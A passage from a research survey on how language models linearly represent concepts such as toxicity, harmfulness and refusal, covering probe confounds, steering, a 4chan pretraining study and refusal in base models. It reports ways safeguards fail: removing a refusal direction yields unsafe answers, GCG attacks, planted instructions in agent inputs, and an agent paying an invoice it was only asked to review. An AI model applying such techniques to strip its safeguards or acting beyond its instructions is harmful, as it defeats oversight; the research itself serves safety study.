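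A measure that uses no counts predicted faithfulness better. The researchers gave the model only a subject and the words "is known for", and estimated from its internal state how highly it ranked each possible next word. They then found the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation, whether or not that answer is true. This rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a relation is linear when the subject readily evokes the answer, whatever the relation is. This may be compatible with the frequency explanation, since frequent mentions could be the reason a subject evokes an answer. In one of their tests, the formula for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the standard dataset but for only 5 of 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. The model itself named all 22 capitals correctly.

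The size of the correlation also depends on how researchers measure linearity. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the averaging step behind *W* a crude approximation and replace it with a trained probe. With the probe, linearity still varied from model to model, and it also changed with the wording of the relation.

### Why linear storage matters for later training

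Safety training builds on what pretraining left in the model, so it matters whether a linear representation helps a model learn something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by inventing facts that depend on real ones. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, so that every place in Europe went with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on some of the places, without explaining the rule, to see whether a model that had learned that Paris goes with the crab would also choose the crab for Munich.

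They repeated the test with 70 relations and eleven models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's representation of each subject. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new labels carried over to unseen subjects. The correlation was still 0.85 to 0.91 after controlling for how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text. Whether the model could recall the original fact was a weaker predictor. The probe also helped predict the fine-tuned models' errors. Its three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of them, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects.

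Like this experiment, refusal training attaches a new response to a category the model may already represent. If the same pattern holds, refusals will spread along whichever distinction is easiest to read linearly, which might be harm, rudeness or topic. This is still a guess, since none of the 70 relations concerned safety. But it gives developers a reason to care how cleanly the base model represents harmfulness, as well as whether it can recognise harmful text.

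### A toy transformer with one rare pattern

Li and colleagues extended the frequency idea from facts to toxicity, starting with a very small transformer. They trained it on data from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. Each generator produced four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated all twelve as features. The model's representations had only four dimensions, so the features had to overlap.

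Their entanglement measure is the largest absolute cosine introduced earlier. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, a theorem known as the Welch bound limits how low it can go:

largest entanglement ≥ √[ (*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1) × *M*) ] = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

The bound applies to the most entangled feature in the set. A single feature can score lower if the others are packed closer together. In a model with little spare room, a cleaner direction for toxicity might therefore make the directions for other concepts less clean.

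Li and colleagues made one generator rarer than the other two and trained ten models on each mix. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare features' entanglement started higher but fell sharply toward that level as their share of the data grew. That level was still almost twice the bound.

This is good evidence that rarity can cause overlap. But the experiment varied how often each feature occurred using training sequences that each came from a single generator, so no two features appeared together. It therefore can't show how more data would affect a concept that usually appears with another.

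### Adding 4chan to the pretraining text

Li and colleagues then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on different mixes of C4 and 4chan data. C4 is a collection of web pages filtered to remove toxic and low-quality text. The 4chan data consisted of posts from the anonymous forum's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, so that a loss of clean text could not explain any effect, and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models per mix, on 20 to 26 billion tokens each.

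To see whether the models represented toxicity better, the researchers trained probes on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and benign machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. They trained a separate probe for every attention head and compared only the two extremes, the models with 0% and 25% 4chan data. Average accuracy was higher with 4chan data, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The gain was small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, and steering uses only the best heads. The researchers also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 closest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about six in the 0% model and eleven in the 25% model.

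The main test was whether the toxicity was easier to remove. The team steered the 30 best heads away from toxicity at three strengths, then gave the models 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The latter contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scored the replies from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. They measured damage to general ability with cross-entropy loss, the average surprisal per token on ordinary web text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Lower is better in every column.

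| Intervention | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
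| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was the more toxic of the two without intervention, but the less toxic after any of the interventions was applied to both.

But comparing the models at the same nominal steering strength favors the 4chan model, because steering raised its loss more. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). The 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, with 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts, with 14.28 against 13.33.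 With weak steering, where the losses are also close, it does better on both sets. Its advantage under steering is therefore clear only on ToxiGen, the set the researchers had used for their probes.

Prompting and preference training give better evidence. With the prompt, both models had a loss of 2.62, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the 4chan model scored 13.02 on Real Toxicity Prompts, compared with 29.67 for the clean model, and their losses differed by only 0.02. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, gained only about two points. Neither prompting nor DPO requires finding a toxicity direction first, so these gains don't depend on the quality of the probes.

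Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. The steered 4chan model also had a loss of 3.23, and a model that writes worse text in general may also fail to write harmful text.

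### Whether the toxicity direction became less entangled

Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity had a less entangled representation in models trained on more toxic text. But they computed their entanglement measure only for the toy transformer. For OLMo-1B, they inferred entanglement from the probes and from how easily the models could be detoxified, neither of which measures overlap. A probe can become more accurate because a concept takes up a larger part of the representation, even if the concept's angle to other concepts stays the same.

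The loss figures are also inconclusive. If the toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts, moving along it should do less damage to the rest of the model. At medium and strong settings, steering did more damage to the 4chan model. It also removed more toxicity, perhaps because the same setting moved that model's representations further. At the medium setting, steering removed more toxicity per unit of added loss from the 4chan model on both sets, but that model also had more to remove. At the strong setting, the two models were about equal by this measure. A direct test would be to compute the cosines between toxicity and a fixed list of other concepts in all the OLMo-1B models, but no one seems to have done this.

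*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives some independent evidence that concepts that are easier to read from a model are also easier to steer. It scored 24 concepts by how well a model's outputs separated them linearly. In five models, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could change the probability of the intended output. Scores from one model predicted steering in others almost as well, which would make sense if similar training text had given the models similar representations. But the steering measure covers only the intended effect, and Mueller and colleagues found that a direction can have a strong effect on its own concept and still change others.

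The experiment also did not isolate toxicity. Posts on a politics forum differ from filtered web pages in topic, tone and format as well as abuse. They are short, informal replies, and many are about the ethnic and religious groups that appear in ToxiGen. Reading more about these groups may help a model tell neutral remarks about them from hostile ones. A probe needs that distinction because ToxiGen's benign statements mention the same groups, so detecting the topic is not enough. A useful control would add the same amount of civil text from a similar forum. If that improved the probes and the detoxification nearly as much, toxicity would not be the main reason for the gain.

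Steered toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. A simple rule that more examples give a cleaner concept doesn't predict this rise. With supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test set. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size and advise developers to find their own. Each mix had only two training runs, so the exact position of the minimum is uncertain.

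### Later tests with other concepts

Later work relevant to this conclusion studies other concepts instead of repeating the experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussion of misbehaving ones. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a bad action and then rejects it. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier findings that models benefit from examples of what to avoid. But unlike 4chan posts, which are just toxic, its documents also show the right choice.

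The conclusion may not extend to dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data, which produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. The paper speculates that including bad data helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

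In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed most medical tokens from the pretraining text and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Linear probes could still tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So the models still represented medicine as a broad category, with less clear distinctions inside it.

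The broad category was enough for refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained the filtered model to refuse medical questions and answer others, it refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. Less data led to better control here, which appears to contradict Li and colleagues. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it had not. This doesn't work for toxicity, because a model trained without abusive text has still been trained on most of the words used in abuse, so it has to distinguish abuse by context.

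### Scarcity and correlation

A concept can be entangled with others because it is rare or because it is correlated with another concept. If it is too rare to be worth a direction of its own, the model may represent it in a direction that overlaps with an unrelated concept's. A common concept can also be entangled if it nearly always appears with another, because representing the two separately does little to reduce the training loss. Li and colleagues' toy transformer shows the effect of scarcity, and the merged pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks show the effect of correlation. Discussions of "entanglement" often treat scarcity and correlation as one problem.

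*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidental from structural overlap. Overlap is incidental when a model packs unrelated features together because they seldom occur at the same time, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural when it reflects a real pattern in the data, such as the order of the days of the week. Correlated concepts therefore overlap structurally. A scarce concept is a natural candidate for incidental overlap. It seldom occurs alongside anything else, so sharing a direction with another concept rarely causes an error.

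The two problems need different remedies, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model stores only whether a document is about weapons and guesses from this whether it is harmful. With the best linear guess, its average squared error is

error = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²)

where *p* is the share of documents that are harmful and *r* is the correlation between harm and weapons. The error is also what the model would save by representing harm separately. Scarcity makes the first part of the formula small and correlation makes the last part small, so both reduce the incentive to separate the concepts. In the earlier example, with harm in 10% of documents and a correlation of 0.78, the error is about 0.036. An unrelated concept in fewer than 4% of documents would give the model as much to gain.

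In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, eight are harmful and about weapons, two are harmful but about something else, two are about weapons but harmless, and the other 988 are neither. A developer can add 40 more documents.

| Training text | Harmful share | Correlation of harm with weapons | Error from guessing harm by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 documents | 1.0% | 0.80 | 0.0036 |
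| With 40 more harmful documents about weapons | 4.8% | 0.96 | 0.0038 |
| With 20 harmful documents on other subjects and 20 harmless ones about weapons | 2.9% | 0.24 | 0.0263 |

The first addition makes harmful text almost five times as common but barely changes the incentive, because it contains no new exceptions. The second adds half as many harmful documents and makes the incentive about seven times as large. Almost any additional examples would help with a scarce concept that doesn't regularly appear alongside another, but for correlated concepts the developer needs documents in which one appears without the other. Even a stronger incentive may not be enough if the model has no room for a second direction, as the earlier example of one shared dimension showed.

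Scarcity and correlation can also distort what researchers' tools find, even when the model represents the concepts separately. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. The largest had about 12 million working features. A concept that appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of getting its own feature, and rarer concepts usually got none. According to the paper, information about such a concept may still be spread over several related features, so a missing feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

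Correlation can distort a direction in a similar way. In image models, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that the directions for "beard" and "mustache" align because the two often appear together in the dataset and each direction is trained without information about the other. Adding more photographs of bearded men with mustaches would not separate them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem with steering directions in language models. Testing on a larger set with the same imbalance would only measure the wrong direction more precisely.

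Some overlap between concept directions doesn't need to be fixed. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that directions can overlap because the concepts are related in meaning, and that forcing them to be perpendicular may distort both. The aim for a safety-relevant concept is therefore a direction that gives correct results on the exceptions, even if it is not perpendicular to the directions of related concepts.

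The 4chan experiment made toxicity more common and probably also tied it more closely to politics, ethnic groups and the style of an anonymous forum. The first change could explain why the models became easier to detoxify, and the second could explain why the benefit shrank beyond 10%. At least for steering, a simpler explanation for the shrinking benefit is that the unsteered models became more toxic up to a share of 20%, so a fixed amount of steering had more toxicity to remove. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the amount of toxic text without changing its topics and style, and vice versa.

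## What does a measured harmfulness direction capture?

Researchers find a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful texts with harmless ones, so the measured direction usually captures harm mixed with other differences between the two sets, such as vocabulary, phrasing or format. Tests that better control for these differences still find a signal for harm, so much of the mixing comes from the test data and not from the model. In chat models, harm also correlates closely with refusal, and early work did not separate the two. Later work found different directions for them, at least in some layers.

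### Probes that fail on new datasets

*False Sense of Security* tested probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish one dataset of harmful requests from one of harmless requests, using the last token's representation in the final layer. On held-out requests from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

Accuracy fell sharply when the test requests came from datasets not used in training. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions identified at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing safeguards, and at most 43% of those in AdvBench. In the worst cases they identified almost none. They correctly classified 79–95% of the requests in Dolly, another general set of harmless instructions, so their main error was classifying harmful requests as harmless.

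Random guessing would have caught about half of the harmful requests, so the probes must have learned something that was misleading on the new data. That may partly have been grammar, because the two harmful training sets are mostly questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well in training and then classify AdvBench requests as harmless. The threshold may also have contributed. A probe can score everything in a new dataset too low and still rank its harmful requests above harmless ones, but accuracy doesn't measure that ranking.

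A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, had an accuracy of 84–100% on the familiar datasets, and above 95% for most combinations. If word counts are enough to separate two datasets, a probe's high accuracy on them is no evidence that the probe detects a concept of harm.

A more direct test used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these new requests as harmless, but the probes still flagged 63–92% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same innocent requests, the probes classified most of them as harmless. The table shows the percentage of requests that probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench classified correctly.

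| Model | Original requests | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

*False Sense of Security* concludes that the probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill".

Changing the probe or the layer did not solve the problem. A small neural network probe was as accurate as the simpler probes on familiar data and failed about as badly on the cleaned requests. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into meanings, were already 94–98% accurate on familiar data. Probes on base models caught 33–47% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 34–43% for chat models, so safety training is unlikely to have created the shortcut.

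### High scores from an untrained network

An exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace shows that a high score can mean little. They followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint they computed directions for seven kinds of harmful request, such as violence, hate speech, financial crime and privacy violations, using harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca.

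Each direction's score is its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, when the model's weights were still close to random. At that point the model has learned almost nothing about language, so it can't have a concept of harm. But it gives each token its own vector, and its layers pass on a rough mixture of the tokens in the text, so subtracting one average from another works much like counting words.

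When a language model reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded requests then rose unevenly during pretraining and were high after fine-tuning. This later rise is better evidence of a learned concept than the high early scores on the original requests.

Maruyama and Pace also used the cleaned and rephrased requests from *False Sense of Security*. When they compared harmful requests with cleaned ones of the same form, the untrained network scored only 0.5–0.7, and the scores rose fairly steadily with training. When they used the rephrased requests instead, the early scores were high again, because GPT-4o had rephrased only the harmless requests and style once again separated the two groups. The same problem weakens the evidence in the last column of the table above. The probes may have classified the rephrased requests as harmless because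 GPT-4o's style resembles that of Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model wrote.

As a check, the researchers also measured a direction for true and false statements about cities. It started with a much lower AUROC and improved gradually, so the method doesn't always give an untrained network a high score. They also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but single runs at late checkpoints varied so widely that one run with shuffled labels is not a reliable control.

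The seven directions overlapped throughout training but never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close together, while privacy stayed apart. However, some of this overlap follows from the method. Every direction is the average of one harmful category minus the same Alpaca average. Call two category averages *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the Alpaca average *a*, and suppose that all three are equally long and perpendicular to one another. Then

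(*c*₁ − *a*) · (*c*₂ − *a*) = *a* · *a*

Each difference has a squared length of 2(*a* · *a*), so the cosine is 0.5, even though the two categories have nothing in common. This could explain why the pattern was partly visible at the first checkpoint. Using a separate harmless set for each category, such as innocent privacy questions to compare with harmful ones, would remove the shared term.

### Why a failed probe does not mean a missing concept

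If phrasing separates a probe's training examples as accurately as harm does, training won't favour a direction for harm over one for phrasing. Kumar and colleagues' proof implies that the probe may use phrasing even when harm alone would be enough to separate the examples. If such a probe fails on new data, its failure shows that the original datasets confounded harm with something else, but the model may still represent harm along a direction that the probe missed.

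The models in *False Sense of Security* do seem to have the concept of harmfulness. When the researchers asked three of them whether requests were safe, the models were right about 96.5–100% of the requests in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. These datasets include the harmful ones on which the probes had failed.

This comparison has limits. The researchers report the models' answers only for the original requests, in which a word like "bomb" may be enough to identify the right answer, and not for the cleaned requests, which would have been a harder test. A model might also compute whether a request is harmful only when prompted to, and a probe on the request alone would then find less information about harmfulness.

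The same paper plots the representations along the directions in which they vary most, and the harmful and cleaned requests fall in the same cluster. The model may still distinguish them along a direction that accounts for little of the total variation, if most of that variation comes from length, grammar and subject.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by matching texts in pairs. The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages, so pairing doesn't change the formula for a direction. But anything the two texts in each pair share cancels out, including properties the researcher hasn't thought of.

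*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied toxicity using pairs of sentences with similar meanings but different wording. In one set, a language model wrote a toxic and a non-toxic version of each source sentence. In another, people had rewritten toxic sentences in civil language. When looking for the attention heads that contribute to toxicity, the team also treated topic, meaning and style as possible confounders. They summarised the outputs of all the heads in 32 numbers and controlled for these statistically. Steering the selected heads reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the comparison methods did.

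Pairs like these isolate toxic wording only if the meaning stays the same, which is difficult with hate speech. Some of the source sentences come from a collection of implicit hate speech, which often contains no rude words. A civil version that keeps the meaning may still be hateful. If the civil version removes the hatred, it changes the content as well as the tone, so the direction captures some harmfulness along with toxicity.

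A stricter design keeps the words at the measured position identical, so a probe can't use them to tell the two cases apart. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used pairs of messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The final message is the same in both, and only an earlier clause reveals whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. The researchers also phrased each intention in eight ways and tested each probe on a phrasing left out of its training. The study wasn't about harm, but the design would suit it. For example, the same question about a fatal dose could follow a clause that shows the speaker is a nurse checking a prescription, or one that reveals a plan to poison someone.

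### A direction that mostly detected instructions

A clear example of a direction that seemed to detect harm comes from research on AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document that an agent reads. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the changes planted instructions cause in an agent's representation from the changes ordinary text causes.

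They then checked what this direction detects in one model, Qwen3-8B. In one condition, they kept the planted text's wording around the instruction but changed the instruction's goal to a harmless one.

| Added text | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless text with no instruction | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction in the wrapper | +8.6 | 98% |
| Malicious instruction in the same wrapper | +21.5 | 100% |

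At the threshold the researchers used, the direction detected planted instructions, whether or not they were harmful. It flagged harmless instructions almost as often as malicious ones. It never flagged long text without an instruction, so it was not simply detecting length. The average score was 36 points higher for text with a malicious instruction than for ordinary text, and 23 points higher for text with a harmless one.

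A weaker signal for harm remained when the researchers held the wrapper fixed. They could still separate malicious goals from harmless ones, including goals they had not used in the fitting. The separation score averaged 0.97 out of a perfect 1 across layers 20 to 32. It fell to 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions that affect the outside world. Some of the apparent harm signal was therefore probably a signal for that kind of action, but most of the separation remained.

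### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

Even a well-controlled harmfulness direction may cover only one kind of harm. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compares harmful content, which is visible in a request or an action, with unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits its context. An agent uses a tool unsafely if it pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review, even though none of its messages looks harmful.

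Their pairs for unsafe tool use are unusually strict. Both members contain identical messages and the same final action, but one omits some information from the description of the tool the agent uses. The pairs for harmful content are more loosely controlled because their wording can differ. Both members have the same scenario and tools, but only one contains something harmful.

The researchers measured how often the unsafe member of a pair scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance. They first tested three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards' own outputs did no better than chance on unsafe tool use but ranked more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs correctly. Directions inside the guards ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and those inside general-purpose models up to 98%. When the researchers removed the same information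 from a tool that the agent never used, accuracy was close to chance. The direction therefore detects more than missing text, but it may be detecting that an agent has used a poorly described tool, which is narrower than unsafe action in general.

In two general-purpose models, the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular in most layers. A cosine near zero could also mean that one of the directions was mostly noise, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each kind of harm at random and computed a direction from each half. The directions from the two halves had cosines of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other, so the directions were fairly stable. In all three guards, a direction found for one kind of harm was also worse at ranking pairs of the other kind.

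This split-half check would improve many studies of entanglement, because noise makes two overlapping directions look more separate than they are. The two kinds of harm came from different benchmarks, which could also make their directions differ. However, Jiao and Anderson found the same pattern when they tested transfer within a single benchmark.

### Crossing topic, tone and harm

None of the studies in this section varies topic, tone and harm independently. *CausalDetox* varies toxic wording while trying to keep the meaning. The cleaned requests keep the phrasing but change topic and harm together, as when bread replaces bombs. The agent study keeps the wrapper fixed, but its harmless and malicious goals also differ in topic.

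The balanced test set suggested earlier for harm and rudeness would need at least eight groups of equal size to cover topic as well. Subtracting the average of the four harmless groups from the average of the four harmful ones would cancel the average effects of topic and tone. A researcher could also compute one harm direction from the polite requests and another from the rude ones. If the two were about as similar as directions from two random halves of the polite requests, tone would have little effect on how the model represents harm. If they were much less similar, harm and rudeness would interact, and no single direction would describe harm well in both tones.

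### From one refusal direction to two concepts

The same problem of confounded data affected early work on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted the average representation of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones in each of several chat models. To remove the resulting direction *r* from a representation *h*, the researchers subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

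*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

The chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing *r* at every layer and token lowered the refusal rate and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding *r* made them refuse harmless instructions.

This showed that the direction controls refusal, but it didn't show what the direction represents. A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages reflects refusal as well as harm. Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction was also a harmfulness direction and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

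*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used the models' mistakes to break this correlation. The researchers collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, then compared their representations with those of correctly handled requests. They made the comparison at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, the fixed text that chat software adds to mark the start of the model's turn. They chose the second position because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the template's closing tokens.

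Requests that the model handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. For example, a harmful request that the model would go on to answer resembled other harmful requests at the first position, but resembled harmless requests that the model had answered at the second. The second grouping isn't conclusive, since the model might answer a harmful request because it has misclassified it as harmless.

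The steering test described earlier gives better evidence because a model would use opposite words to refuse a request and to judge it harmful. The models saw harmless requests and had to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Only steering along the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer to "Certainly".

If the harmfulness direction only caused refusals, steering along it should have favoured "No", but the answer changed the other way. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because a push toward refusal could produce "No" whatever the model's judgement. The result is consistent with the refusal direction not changing that judgement, but doesn't prove it.

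Training a chat model on harmless examples sometimes weakens its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied probes from the original models to the fine-tuned ones. At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before fine-tuning. At the end of the chat template, they kept 38% of their original separation in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

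Part of that loss was unrelated to harm, since a control probe for request length kept only 58% of its separation at the same position in the models with weakened refusals. New harm probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered 67% of the separation, so some of the information had moved to a different direction. The contrast between the two positions also held on matched safe and unsafe requests from XSTest, so different wording is unlikely to explain it.

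Some attacks on safeguards also suppress the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place.

### More than one direction for refusal

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction view in 2025 by finding cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, the model's lack of an ability, and unclear requests. The directions differed, but those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest.

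However, steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper used sparse autoencoders to explain this, and found a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, plus others that affect the style of each. Two directions can therefore have low cosine similarity and still change the model's behaviour in nearly the same way, if both include the part that later layers use.

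*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the separate categories that Maruyama and Pace found, although their categories shared a set of harmless requests, which makes the amount of overlap hard to interpret. Harmfulness directions may vary more because subjects such as fraud and violence have little vocabulary in common, whereas chatbots tend to refuse in similar words whatever the topic.

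Steering also suggests that harmfulness is only one cause of refusal. When Maruyama and Pace steered the finished chat model toward harmfulness, it refused much more, in some cases almost every request. Steering it the other way reduced refusals only modestly. Directions from early checkpoints produced nonsense or had no reliable effect. Those from about 100,000 steps into pretraining onward had modest effects of the expected kind, and those from after fine-tuning had much stronger ones. The later pretraining directions therefore capture something that affects whether the chat model refuses. But they come from the same confounded datasets, so they might partly capture phrasing.

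### How the overlap changes by layer

Whether harmfulness and refusal count as entangled also depends on which layer researchers measure. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine peaked around layer 12 and was lowest from about layer 20 to layer 28. By layer 27 the directions were nearly perpendicular.

One interpretation is that the middle layers use a common signal to recognise a harmful request, and later layers then separate the judgement from the response. But a low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions could also reflect token position rather than the concept. The researchers computed both directions from the same 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from a general chat dataset, changing only where they read the representation. They used the end of the request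 for harmfulness and the end of the template for refusal.

A second set of directions makes it less likely that position is the only cause. Chua and colleagues averaged the model's representations over the first 32 tokens of its answers. For refusal, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same requests, which largely cancels out the subject of the request. For harmfulness, they compared harmful answers with harmless ones. At layer 27, each direction matched its counterpart from the prompt, while the directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. If position were the only cause, directions for the same concept should also have differed between the prompt and the answer.

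At layer 12, all four directions overlapped heavily. A researcher would conclude from that layer alone that the model represents harm and refusal as nearly the same thing, and from layer 27 alone that it separates them almost completely. The four-direction pattern appeared in all five model families that the team tested, but a single cosine for a whole model would not show it.

### Refusal before safety training

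Some base models already refuse harmful requests, so comparing a chat model with its base model may not show whether pretraining or safety training linked harm with refusal. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted answers that began with common refusal phrases, so they may have missed some refusals. Small changes to the prompt can also shift the rates for base models considerably.

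In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusals often sounded like a chatbot's. Removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated them, and adding the chat model's direction to the base model increased them. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

The likely reason is that their pretraining text differed from ordinary web text written before chatbots. Both models came out after ChatGPT, so their text may have included its answers. Commenters on the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and added instructions with answers. Gemma's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Either practice could make a model more likely to continue a harmful request with a refusal.

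The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a useful comparison because the web text it was trained on predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Some were statements that it did not understand or could not help. Removing the refusal direction did not reliably stop the refusals, so this model may refuse by a different mechanism. It is also less capable than the newer models, which could explain some of the difference.

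A later check found that Pythia 12B, another model trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, so chatbot output can't be the only cause of refusal in base models. Other possible causes are that people decline requests in ordinary text and that the prompts labelled the speaker the model had to imitate as an "assistant". As one commenter suggested, a base model would probably predict fewer refusals from a speaker labelled "henchman".

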